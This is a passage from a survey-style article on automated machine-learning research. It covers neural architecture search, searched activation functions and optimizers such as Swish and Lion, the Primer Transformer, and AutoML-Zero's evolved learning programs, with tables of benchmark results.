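The selection process was unreliable too. Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS four times and retrained the architecture each run selected. The one that ranked best after 100 epochs was the worst of the four after 600. They also examined 12 architecture-search papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

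In *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared three search methods, ENAS, DARTS and NAO, with random sampling. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds and trained one random design for each seed.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.9 | 96.79% |
| DARTS | 60.6 | 96.62% |
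| NAO | 62.0 | 96.86% |
| Random design | 60.1 | 96.44% |

Yu and colleagues concluded that the methods performed about as well as random selection. That is right for text, where NAO did significantly worse than random selection and the other two were indistinguishable from it. It is a little too harsh for images, where their own statistical tests show that ENAS and NAO had a real advantage of less than half a point.

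They then looked for the cause in a space of only 32 recurrent cells, which was small enough to check completely, and trained each cell ten times. The ranking from shared weights had a correlation of −0.004 with the true ranking, so it contained no useful information. For image cells the correlation was 0.195. Without weight sharing, the image searches beat random sampling by a significant margin. This suggests that the search strategies could learn, but that the shortcut of sharing weights produced bad scores.

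The broadest comparison came from Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*. They ran eight methods on five image collections. For each combination they trained eight searched designs and eight random ones from the same space with the same procedure, and calculated the relative improvement:

RI = 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

In 13 of the 40 results, the search method did worse than the average random design. The results ranged from a loss of 3.44% to a gain of 2.87%. Only PDARTS beat the average random design on all five datasets.

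Yang and colleagues also fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. Their accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Choosing the best of the 214 gained about half a point over picking one at random, and part of that gain was luck, because retraining the same design with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average. No search strategy could have gained much in this space because the designs' accuracies were so close together.

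Training procedure affected accuracy much more than search did. Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs using procedures that ranged from basic to elaborate, with longer runs, wider layers and several methods of altering the images. Accuracy differed by more than three points between the simplest and most elaborate procedures, while the largest gain from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the most elaborate procedure, one random design reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record.

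The criticism applies most strongly to the methods that use little compute. Yang and colleagues included only searches that took less than four GPU-days, and six of the eight were variants of DARTS or relied on weight sharing in the same way. Searches that used more compute had already been tested against random search and beaten it. Zoph and colleagues found that, after short training, the best design from reinforcement learning was more than one point ahead of the best from random search, and Real and colleagues found an advantage over random search in repeated runs. Even so, most of the final networks' quality came from the search space or the training.

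### Where search has paid off

Search has been more useful where designers have to balance accuracy against speed on a particular device. Designs with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in speed, and the fastest choice for each layer depends on details of the chip that are hard to work out by hand but easy for a computer to measure.

*Searching for MobileNetV3* (Howard et al., 2019) combined two searches. One chose the structure of the blocks using speeds measured on phones, and the other trimmed the number of filters layer by layer. The researchers then redesigned the slow first and last layers by hand and added an activation function that takes less computation. The larger MobileNetV3 network was about 20% faster than the hand-designed MobileNetV2 and 3.2 points more accurate on ImageNet.

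Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used a reward that penalises computation:

reward = accuracy × (operations / 400 million)^(−0.07)

A network that needs twice the target number of operations loses about 5% of its reward. The search found a small network, which Tan and Le enlarged using their own rule for increasing depth, width and image size together. The largest version had 66 million parameters and reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet. This matched the leading network in 2019, an enlarged AmoebaNet that had also come from a search and had more than eight times as many parameters.

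It is hard to say how much of this success came from search, since the enlargement rule also improved networks that people had designed. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello et al., 2021) applied newer training and scaling methods to the residual network of 2015. On Google's own chips, the resulting networks were 1.7 to 2.7 times faster than EfficientNets of similar accuracy.

### Adapting trained language models

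Training thousands of large language models to compare their designs would be far too expensive, so researchers have instead started from an already trained model.

In *Puzzle*, Bercovich and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia search for a more efficient version of a trained Transformer. For each layer, they prepare substitutes that need less memory or computation, such as attention with fewer keys and values, a narrower feed-forward part (which processes each word separately), or nothing. They train each substitute to imitate the output of the part it replaces, then insert the substitutes one at a time and measure how much the model's predictions change. An optimisation program then chooses one option for every layer, keeping the total change as small as possible within limits on memory and speed. The team briefly trains the assembled model to recover lost performance.

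Computing the scores this way takes much less compute, because each part is trained separately and the program adds up their effects. When applied to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the approach produced a 51-billion-parameter model that ran about 2.2 times as fast on one GPU and kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark performance.

*Jet-Nemotron* (Gu et al., 2025) used search to decide which layers of a trained model still needed full attention, which takes more computation per word as the text gets longer. The researchers replaced most of the attention layers with a kind that needs less computation. They designed the replacement layer themselves but used search to adjust the sizes of the new layers. The resulting small model matched others of its size and generated long texts up to 53.6 times faster.

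Some released models have come from this kind of work. In 2025 Nvidia used Puzzle to make two of its Llama-Nemotron models by cutting down Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and in 2026 it used Puzzle to make a smaller version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Liquid AI, which builds models for phones and laptops, chose the layers of its LFM2 models (2025) with a search that measured speed and memory use on real devices. The result was a simple mixture of short convolutions and a few attention layers.

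In these cases, search makes a model cheaper to run. The technical reports for the main Chinese open-weight families, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, describe architectures that people designed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose too little about their largest models for outsiders to know whether search helped shape them.

Starting from a trained model also keeps the search close to that model. A substitute part scores well if it imitates the original, so a design that worked on different principles and needed entirely different weights would appear to make the model worse.

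### Inventions outside the spaces

The early searches could find only architectures built from their lists of allowed operations. In NASNet's space, every operation is a convolution, a form of pooling or the identity, and two results can only be added or concatenated. A convolution multiplies its input by weights that are the same for every picture, whereas attention multiplies queries by keys, both of which the network computes from the input. Nothing in the space multiplies two computed quantities, so the search could not have found attention however many architectures it sampled.

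SENet is an even closer example, because it was the human design that tied with NASNet on ImageNet. It averages each of a layer's outputs over the whole image, calculates a scaling factor for each output from these averages, and multiplies the output by that factor. NASNet's search space has no such multiplication either, so the search could not have found SENet's main idea. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet use this idea, but only because people had added it to the parts available to the search.

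| Invention | What it requires | Was it in the early spaces? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connection | Adding a layer's input to its output | Yes for NASNet, AmoebaNet and DARTS; Zoph and Le's image space could only concatenate |
| SENet's scaling | Multiplying outputs by factors computed from the picture | Not in the image spaces |
| Attention | Multiplying computed queries and keys | No |
| Transformer | Processing a text without recurrence | No, because every text cell was recurrent |
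| Adam | Changing the update rule | No, because people fixed the optimizer |

Zoph and Le's search space for text allowed computed quantities to be multiplied, so it could express gates like those of the LSTM, and it included a memory variable modelled on the LSTM's. But every candidate combined the current word with a state carried over from the previous word. Seven months after their paper appeared, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer, which does not need that carried-over state. Zoph and Le's controller used a form of attention to select which layers to connect, but it could not put attention into the networks it designed.

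By the standard of novelty used for human work, the early searched cells count as composed, because they arrange known operations in a new way. Later searches, such as those behind the Evolved Transformer and Primer, could rearrange attention because people had already invented it. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) have a language model build the search space. They observe that even efficient search methods still depend on spaces that experts design by hand and must rebuild for each new task.

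## Searched formulas: activation functions, optimizers and Transformer parts

Early architecture searches arranged parts supplied by people. From 2017, researchers at Google also searched for the parts themselves, including activation functions, optimizers and the inside of a Transformer block. These searches usually produce a formula one or two lines long. Anyone can compare such a formula with the earlier literature and use it in another network, so its novelty and adoption are fairly easy to judge.

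### Swish

In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) built candidates from "core units". A core unit applies a one-input function (such as x², sin x or max(x, 0)) to each of two inputs, then combines the results with a two-input function (such as addition or multiplication). With 25 one-input and 10 two-input functions, there were 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 possible single units, few enough that they could test them all. Chaining several units gave around 10^12 candidates, so they searched these with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, as Zoph and Le had done for architectures. To test a candidate, they substituted it for ReLU in a small residual network and trained the network for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10.

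Simple formulas did best. The top candidates needed only one or two core units, while formulas with division mostly failed because the output explodes when the denominator is near zero. The team tried eight of the best in three larger networks, and six of them still worked well. It chose one for further study and named it Swish:

f(x) = x · σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With β = 1, Swish turns 2 into 1.76, −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03, while ReLU gives 2, 0 and 0. The Swish curve dips slightly below zero and comes back up. At β = 0, Swish is the straight line x/2, and as β grows it approaches ReLU. The network can learn β during training, or the designer can fix it at 1.

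Swish takes only one core unit to express, with βx and x as inputs, because the search's list of two-input functions already contained σ(x₁) · x₂.

Swish beat ReLU on all nine models that Ramachandran and colleagues compared. Its lead over the best of the other human-designed functions was much smaller, as these ImageNet accuracies show (medians where the team ran a network three times):

| Network | ReLU | Swish | Best other human design |
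|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 72.0% | 74.2% | 74.2% (PReLU) |
| Mobile NASNet-A | 73.6% | 74.9% | 74.7% (PReLU) |
| Inception-v3 | 78.4% | 78.7% | 78.7% (Softplus) |
| Inception-v4 | 79.2% | 79.3% | 79.6% (Softplus) |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 79.6% | 80.2% | 80.2% (Softplus) |

Swish's advantage was its consistency across models. Softplus, for example, did well on the larger image networks but scored about four BLEU points below Swish in a Transformer for translation.

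Earlier in 2017, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya had already proposed x · σ(x) for reinforcement learning, under the name now usually written SiLU. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that this is Swish with β = 1. GELU, a human design from 2016, has nearly the same shape as Swish with β = 1.4. The survey *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) credits Elfwing and colleagues with the β = 1 version but still describes Swish as the first activation function to come from an automated search. The search added the adjustable β, which made little difference. On Mobile NASNet-A, the version with a fixed β scored 74.7% and the version with a learned β scored 74.9%.

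Swish reached language models through a human design. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, tried several gated versions of the Transformer's feed-forward part, including one called SwiGLU:

SwiGLU(x) = Swish(xW) ⊙ (xV)

W and V are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, so one branch controls how much of the other gets through. The gate comes from earlier work by Dauphin and colleagues. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families all use SwiGLU layers, normally with β fixed at 1, which gives the curve that Elfwing and colleagues wrote down before the search ran. The search's contribution was to show that this curve worked well in many kinds of network, which is probably why Shazeer tried it.

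### PowerSign and AddSign

The space of core units was based on one that Bello, Zoph and colleagues had made for optimizers. In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a controller assembled update rules from ready-made quantities, such as the gradient g (the slope of the loss for one weight), its running average m, and the signs of both. Two of the resulting rules compare those signs:

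PowerSign: step = η · e^(sign(g) · sign(m)) · g

AddSign: step = η · (1 + sign(g) · sign(m)) · g

PowerSign multiplies the step by e (about 2.72) when the new gradient has the same sign as the running average of gradients, and divides it by e when the signs differ. AddSign doubles the step when the signs match and cancels it when they differ. Both resemble Rprop, a hand-designed method from 1993 that lengthens a weight's step while its gradient keeps the same sign and shortens it when the sign flips.

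Neither rule did well in a later test. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained a small vision Transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches, using several optimizers with tuned learning rates. PowerSign and AddSign both reached about 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet, against 78.9% for AdamW, a version of Adam with a cleaner form of weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

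Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness of such rules partly to the search space. It supplied ready-made running averages, so the controller could change how a rule used momentum but not how it calculated momentum.

### How evolution produced Lion

Chen and colleagues searched for optimizers written as short programs. Each program takes a weight, its gradient, the learning rate and two stored variables, and returns an update and new values for those variables. A program can have any number of lines and is built from 45 mathematical functions. The search mutates a program by inserting a line, deleting a line or changing one argument.

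The search used the evolutionary method behind AmoebaNet, with a population of 1,000 programs that all started as AdamW. Starting from a good program was important because such programs are extremely rare in so open a search space. The team tried more than two million random programs on a small task, and the best was still much worse than AdamW.

A quick check rejected mutated programs that could not run and recognised those that computed the same thing as an earlier one. Of the 200,000 to 300,000 programs in each run, the search tested only 20,000 to 30,000 by training a network, for at most 20 minutes each on one of Google's AI chips (TPUs). The complete search took about 3,000 TPU-days.

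Evolution over whole programs clearly beat both random search and a search that could only adjust AdamW's constants, even though the team gave each of them four times as much compute. Many architecture searches had failed to beat random search.

However, doing well on the small task did not guarantee success on larger ones, and the real uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. In half of 50 runs, the programs started to overfit the small task early, meaning their scores kept improving on it while getting worse on a task about 500 times larger. The team therefore tested promising programs on a task ten times larger, then tested those that beat the baseline on one a hundred times larger, and so on.

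The program that came out of this process still needed human editing. It clipped the gradient and took its arcsine, and the researchers deleted both steps after finding that they made no difference. They also deleted a hyperbolic cosine whose result the next step overwrote. Three lines divided a number by the square root of its own square, which is a roundabout way to get its sign. Two other lines averaged the gradient with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1, and the team merged them into one running average with a constant of 0.99. The result was Lion:

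c = β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

w ← w − η · (sign(c) + λ · w)

m ← β₂ · m + (1 − β₂) · g

Here m is the stored momentum, λ sets the weight decay, and the default values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99.

### One step with Lion and AdamW

Suppose a weight has a stored momentum of 0.02 and its new gradient is −0.10. Lion calculates c = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.10) = 0.008. Lion uses only the sign of c, so it lowers the weight by the full learning rate η, just as it would if c were 8 or 0.000008.

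AdamW gets the same 0.008 for its new momentum but then divides it by the square root of the second moment, a running average of squared gradients. If the second moment was 0.0004 before this step, it is now 0.999 × 0.0004 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00041, whose square root is about 0.020. The weight goes down by 0.008 / 0.020, or about 0.40η. (Both calculations leave out weight decay, and AdamW's also leaves out bias correction, an adjustment for the start of training.)

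The difference is clearer when the new gradient and the momentum nearly cancel. With a gradient of −0.20, c would be −0.002. Lion would move the weight up by the full η, while AdamW would move it by only about 0.10η. Because Lion always takes full steps, it needs a smaller learning rate, often a tenth of AdamW's.

Lion also uses less memory than AdamW because it stores only the momentum for each weight, while AdamW stores both the momentum and the second moment. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a vision Transformer that needed at least 16 chips with AdamW could train on 8 with Lion.

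### Lion's relation to signSGD

Optimizers that use only the sign existed before Lion. Bernstein and colleagues proposed signSGD in 2018, mainly to reduce the data that computers exchange when they train a network together. One version takes the sign of the momentum. If β₁ and β₂ are equal in Lion, c equals the new momentum and Lion becomes that version of signSGD.

Lion's novelty is therefore that it averages the gradient in two ways. In the example above, c falls to 0.008, but the stored momentum only falls to 0.0188. The newest gradient has a weight of 10% in the update but 1% in the stored momentum, which therefore reaches about ten times further back. When Chen and colleagues used a single average for both the update and the stored momentum, accuracy on the small vision Transformer dropped from 79.5% to 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.9%. Lion's whole advantage in that test came from the one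 structural change the search made to a human design.

Chen and colleagues reported their largest gains on images. Lion raised a mid-sized vision Transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 77.4%, and on a much larger image collection it matched AdamW with as little as a fifth of the compute. The ImageNet gain fell to about 0.7 points when the training images were heavily altered, and it was only 0.1 points on an ordinary residual network. Results for language were mixed. Lion trained one model on a collection of books twice as fast as AdamW. But on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), models with up to 7.5 billion parameters reached the same perplexity with Lion as with Adafactor, a memory-saving variant of Adam. The team suggests that optimizers differ less on large, high-quality datasets, which are the kind companies use to train their main language models.

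### Lion, AdamW and Muon under equal conditions

A new optimizer can look good because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the one they compared it with. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for many new optimizers. Using the same settings for every optimizer isn't fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

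They therefore tuned eleven optimizers separately, adjusting one setting at a time until nothing helped. The main comparison used language models of three sizes, each trained on between one and eight times the amount of data that the Chinchilla rule recommends. It included Muon, a human-designed optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes the update about equally strong in every direction. These are the final losses for the smallest and largest amounts of data:

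| Parameters | Training tokens | AdamW | Lion | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2 billion | 3.529 | 3.552 | 3.464 |
| 130 million | 21 billion | 3.262 | 3.252 | 3.240 |
| 300 million | 6 billion | 3.264 | 3.268 | 3.224 |
| 300 million | 48 billion | 3.043 | 3.046 | 3.032 |
| 520 million | 10 billion | 3.110 | 3.108 | 3.073 |
| 520 million | 85 billion | 2.913 | 2.915 | 2.900 |

Across all twelve combinations of model size and data, Lion beat AdamW twice, tied once and lost nine times, usually by less than 0.01. Wen and colleagues found that Lion was no more than 5% slower and that its disadvantage grew with model size. Lion therefore saves memory with almost no loss in quality, but it is not a faster optimizer for language models.

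Muon beat both in all twelve cases, though by less than its supporters had claimed. Its speed-up over AdamW was at most 1.4-fold and fell to about 1.1-fold in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, a size at which the team did not test Lion. Their fitted curves predict that Muon will fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Developers of far larger models have nevertheless used Muon. Wen and colleagues mention Kimi K2, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

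Other comparisons agree only in part. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), by Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, included Lion and ranked two refinements of Adam above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mainly because Semenov's team trained on much smaller batches. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) left Lion out and trained small models with AdamW and Muon from identical starting weights. Muon won all 20 comparisons on equal amounts of data. AdamW won on language when the two were compared by time, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. According to Wen and colleagues, well-optimised code can reduce that overhead to under 10%, so the result may not apply to large training runs.

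A newer search, reported in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), produced an optimizer that uses sign-based updates, as Lion does, along with the scaling used in Adam. Its developers regard this as independent support for the idea behind Lion. The support is weak because the search scored each candidate on runs of only 500 steps, and Wen and colleagues found that early leads often disappear or reverse by the end of training.

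### The Evolved Transformer

In 2019 David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le applied evolutionary search to the Transformer, starting from the human design and scoring candidates on translation. *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022) calls their Evolved Transformer the pioneering architecture search for Transformers in language processing. *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) describes the main discovery as a block with two parallel paths, one using convolution and the other self-attention. So's team reported that the new design could match the original large Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters.

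The search that produced the Evolved Transformer used 200 TPUs and cost up to $150,000, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021). The same paper applied a version of DARTS to the problem for about $1,250 per run and found a design that did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four comparisons. Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot it presented in 2020, but developers of later language models mostly stayed with the ordinary Transformer.

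### Primer and the squared ReLU

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) used evolution to search for programs built from much smaller parts, basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Self-attention was not one of these operations, but a program could build it from them. Random programs as long as the Transformer usually failed, with 78% becoming numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The team therefore filled the starting population with copies of the Transformer, as Chen and colleagues later did with AdamW.

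The search looked for the lowest perplexity after 24 hours of training on one TPU. A change that doubled the time per step could still improve the result if it cut the number of steps needed to a third. The search tested about 25,000 candidates and stopped weak ones early, so each took only about 1.1 hours on average.

The winner, Primer, contained a lot of clutter, including a multiplication by −1.12 that had no effect on quality. So and colleagues removed the changes one at a time and found that two simple ones gave most of the benefit. One adds a small convolution after the queries, keys and values, which mixes each word's numbers with those of the two words before it. The other, which helped most, squares the output of ReLU:

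f(x) = max(x, 0)²

The squared ReLU turns an input of 3 into 9 and an input of 0.5 into 0.25, and negative inputs still become 0. Krotov and Hopfield had studied such functions in 2016, but So and colleagues knew of no one who had shown them to be useful in a Transformer. The squared ReLU is closely related to ReGLU, one of Shazeer's gated layers, which multiplies Ux by max(Vx, 0). If U and V are the same matrix, the result is exactly the squared ReLU. The search had found a function that gives much of the benefit of a gate without a second matrix.

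Primer's compute savings depend heavily on the baseline. With 537 million parameters, Primer matched the quality of the original T5 model, a 2019 Transformer design, using 4.2 times less compute. Its advantage fell to a factor of two against a Transformer with previously published improvements, including SwiGLU. In a test on filling in missing words, Primer did no better than the improved Transformer.

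When So and colleagues chose the best model size for each compute budget, the curves for Primer and the Transformer were roughly parallel, so Primer saved about the same fraction of compute at every scale. They emphasise that the savings grow with compute, but the fraction saved grew only when they kept the model size fixed and trained for longer. They warn that people can "game" such a comparison by overtraining the baseline. Primer's compute multiplier is therefore constant, like Adam's, while the Transformer's grows with scale. The largest model in the study had 1.9 billion parameters.

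Nvidia later used the squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 language models, the largest of which has 340 billion parameters. RWKV, a modern recurrent design, also uses it. Most large models with standard attention have not used the convolution.

### Novelty and adoption

On the four-grade scale, none of these finds counts as invented:

| Find | Novelty | Nearest human precedent | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
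| Swish | Composed; not new at β = 1 | SiLU, GELU | Very wide, through SwiGLU |
| PowerSign, AddSign | Modified | Rprop | Very little |
| Lion | Modified | signSGD with momentum | Limited; includes Google's model for predicting clicks on search ads |
| Evolved Transformer | Composed | Transformer, convolutional networks | Very little |
| Squared ReLU | Composed | Rectified polynomials, ReGLU | Moderate |
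| Primer's convolution | Modified | Earlier mixtures of convolution and attention | Little in standard Transformers |

The most widely adopted find, an activation function, is also the least original. It may have spread partly because it is easy to try. Swapping an activation function takes one line of code and usually works with the existing settings, whereas Lion requires a new learning rate and weight decay, and a bad choice can waste an expensive training run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls Muon the first serious challenger to AdamW in nearly a decade, although Lion had appeared during that period.

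Lion's search space also limited which optimizers the search could find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the space favoured methods resembling popular optimizers and lacked functions needed for more advanced ones such as Shampoo, a human design from 2018 that rescales gradients with whole matrices. Muon and SOAP came out of that line of work, and all the fastest optimizers in Wen and colleagues' tests rescaled gradients with matrices.

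## Searching for the whole learning algorithm: AutoML-Zero and learned update rules

The search that produced Lion started with the gradient of every weight, so it didn't have to discover the use of gradients. Two other lines of research build in fewer assumptions. One evolves complete learning programs from elementary mathematics. The other trains a neural network to serve as the update rule, so the rule doesn't have to fit into a short formula. Both can produce more surprising algorithms, but they make it much harder to find anything that works.

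### Programs made from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) represents each candidate learning algorithm as a program with three functions, Setup, Predict and Learn. The functions share a small memory that holds single numbers, vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers). Setup runs once and fills the memory with starting values. Predict receives one example and outputs a prediction. Learn receives the right answer and can change anything in the memory. Predict and Learn alternate during training, but only Predict runs during validation, so anything the program has learned must already be in memory.

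Each line of an AutoML-Zero program applies one of 65 operations to chosen memory addresses. The researchers picked operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as addition, sines, matrix multiplication and taking the larger of two numbers. They left out derivatives, so a program that uses gradient descent has to compute its gradients from simpler operations.

One of the simplest useful programs predicts a number from a weighted sum. In the version below, v0 is the example, v1 holds the weights, s0 is the right answer and s3 is the learning rate. The last column shows the results for the example (1, 2), whose right answer is 3, with starting weights of (0, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1.

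| Function | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | s1 = dot(v0, v1) | 0 |
| Learn | s2 = s0 − s1 | 3 |
| Learn | s2 = s3 · s2 | 0.3 |
| Learn | v2 = s2 · v0 | (0.3, 0.6) |
| Learn | v1 = v1 + v2 | (0.3, 0.6) |

With the new weights, the prediction for the same example rises from 0 to 1.5. The four Learn lines carry out gradient descent, although no line refers to a derivative.

### Mutations and filters

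The search used AmoebaNet's evolutionary method, starting from empty programs and choosing each parent from ten random candidates. There were three kinds of mutation:

- insert a random line or delete one, with deletion twice as likely, to stop programs from growing needlessly;
- replace all the lines of one function with random lines;
- change one argument of one line, such as a memory address or a constant.

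Many mutations don't affect a program's predictions, for example because they write to an address that no other line reads. To avoid testing the same algorithm twice, the search trained each new program for ten steps, ran it on ten validation examples and compared the resulting 20 predictions with those of earlier programs. If they matched, the new program received the earlier program's score. This check made the search four times as fast. A second filter, called a hurdle, made it a further five times as fast by stopping the training of any program whose accuracy fell below that of the top quarter of the population. The search also stopped programs that produced infinite or undefined numbers, or that took more than four times as long as a plain neural network.

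AutoML-Zero tested candidate programs on tiny tasks, in which they had to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 pictures, such as cats and trucks. A random projection first reduced the 3,072 numbers in each picture to between 8 and 256. The search used 36 of the 45 possible pairs of classes, and the other nine were kept for choosing among the results. Half of the machines used handwritten digits instead, because variety improved the outcome.

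These optimizations let one processor core process 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. The main search ran 10,000 processes for about five days. *automl zero humies competition entry*, submitted by Real, Liang and colleagues for an evolutionary computing award, reports that a single experiment evaluated a trillion algorithms.

### The price of an open space

If a line can use any of 65 operations, with ten possible addresses for each of two inputs and for the output, there are 65 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 65,000 possible lines. A 20-line program then has 65,000^20 variants, or about 10^96. A trillion evaluations would cover about one variant in 10^84. Many variants do the same thing, so there are fewer different algorithms, but still far too many to search exhaustively.

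Real and colleagues measured how rare good programs are by drawing programs at random. They made good programs easier to find by supplying only the operations that a known solution needs and fixing the length of each function. Even so, only about one in ten million beat a hand-written version of the weighted-sum program above. On a slightly harder task, the rate was as low as one in a trillion. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easy task and could be tens of thousands of times faster on harder ones, according to the team's blog post (Real and Liang, 2020, in *AutoML-Zero*).

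By contrast, even the worst random design that Yang and colleagues trained in the DARTS space worked well, because people had already excluded nearly every design that fails.

| Search | What people supplied | Starting point | Candidates tested | Typical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet | Standard layers, fixed outline | Random designs | 20,000 | 25 epochs on CIFAR-10 |
| Lion | Gradients, 45 functions | AdamW | 20,000–30,000 per run | Up to 20 minutes on a TPU |
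| AutoML-Zero | 65 basic operations, three functions | Empty programs | About 10^12 | Under a millisecond on average |

With a fixed compute budget, a more open search space requires less realistic tasks. A smaller share of the candidates in such a space work, so the search has to test more of them and use less compute on each. The tasks therefore have to be small, and some good ideas don't help on small tasks. Convolution, for example, exploits the relationship between neighbouring pixels. An image that has been randomly projected to 16 numbers no longer has neighbouring pixels, so convolution wouldn't help even if the search could build it.

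### What evolved

The best-known result, the rediscovery of backpropagation, came from a restricted version of the search. Real and colleagues generated data with two-layer "teacher" networks with random weights, then used evolution to find programs that fit the teachers' outputs. With a single teacher, evolution produced a program that had the network's form and stored the teacher's weights as constants. Fixed constants no longer worked when there were many teachers (up to 100), and evolution produced a program that learned the weights of both layers by backpropagation.

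The search in this experiment was more restricted than it sounds. The team fixed the number of lines and allowed only the operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, three for Predict and eight for Learn. This excluded operations such as trigonometric functions, but evolution still had to find the right order for the allowed operations and how to connect them.

The team lifted these limits in its main experiment on pictures, where Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations. In 13 of 20 runs, the best program beat a human-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The team then tuned the overall winner's constants, gave its human-designed rivals the same total compute for tuning, and compared their accuracy on full-sized inputs:

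| Pictures (two classes at a time) | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.1% | 85.1% | 59.6% |
| Shrunken ImageNet | 80.8% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 98.6% | 98.2% | 97.9% |

The winner was not a standard two-layer network. It added random noise u to the input x to make a = x + u and subtracted the noise to make b = x − u. It then calculated its output as

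o = aᵀ · W · b

which multiplies every number in a by every number in b and gives each product its own weight in the matrix W. During training, the program divided the gradient by its own length, so that only its direction mattered. For its final predictions, it used the sum of all the weight matrices it had passed through.

The competition entry lists a human precedent for each of these techniques. For instance, the sum of matrices has the same effect on classification as the weight averaging that Polyak and Juditsky described in 1992. Judged by the standard for human work, the program combines known techniques. The accuracy gain is real, but the comparison is with a simple network of a kind that image researchers had long before abandoned for convolutional networks.

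The team also started some searches from the backpropagation program under different conditions. With only 80 training examples, evolution added noise before the ReLU in 8 of 30 runs, compared with none of 30 control runs with 800 examples. With only 10 epochs, a shrinking learning rate appeared in all 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 with 100 epochs. People already commonly use both techniques for the same problems. With ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs calculated the learning rate from the average of the weight matrix, while none of the control runs did. Real and colleagues do not know why. This is the least familiar technique that AutoML-Zero produced, and it may be a quirk of small tasks.

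### What rediscovery shows

Evolutionary search built gradient descent step by step from additions and multiplications, which shows that automated search can do more than rearrange parts that people designed. According to Real and Liang, the earliest useful programs were linear models with fixed weights. A flawed form of gradient descent came next, then a corrected one, and then a series of refinements.

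Evolution could rediscover known algorithms because each step toward them improved the score. A better, unknown algorithm might have no such route, or might help only on tasks much larger than those used in the search. Rediscovery therefore shows that evolution can reach some important ideas without being given them, but it is weak evidence that evolution can reach unknown ones. Real and Liang concluded in 2020 that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

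Researchers could also have overlooked something new, because they tend to notice the pieces they can name. In its experiments with changed conditions, the team partly guarded against this by looking for code that kept reappearing in independent runs, removing it to see whether accuracy fell, and inserting it into simpler programs to see whether accuracy rose. This procedure can identify useful code even if nobody recognises it.

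People still made many of the design choices in AutoML-Zero. They decided that a learner consists of setup, prediction and learning, and that it sees one labelled example at a time. Seeing one example at a time rules out techniques such as batch normalization, which rescales a layer's signals using a whole batch of examples. Programs had no loops, so evolution had to discover each layer of a network separately, which made deep networks almost impossible to find.

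People also had to finish the winning programs. In some, the learning rate was the length of a vector, which happened to be a suitable value on the small tasks but might not be on larger ones. The team found such lines by hand and replaced them with tunable constants.

### After AutoML-Zero

Follow-up work made the search more efficient or applied it to other problems. *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (2023) generalized the duplicate check and tested it on the same space of programs.

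In *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023) evolved programs that control a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk at one metre per second, and at a random moment all the joints of one random leg stopped working. The program received no signal that this had happened, so it had to detect the failure from the robot's movements and change its behaviour within a ten-second trial.

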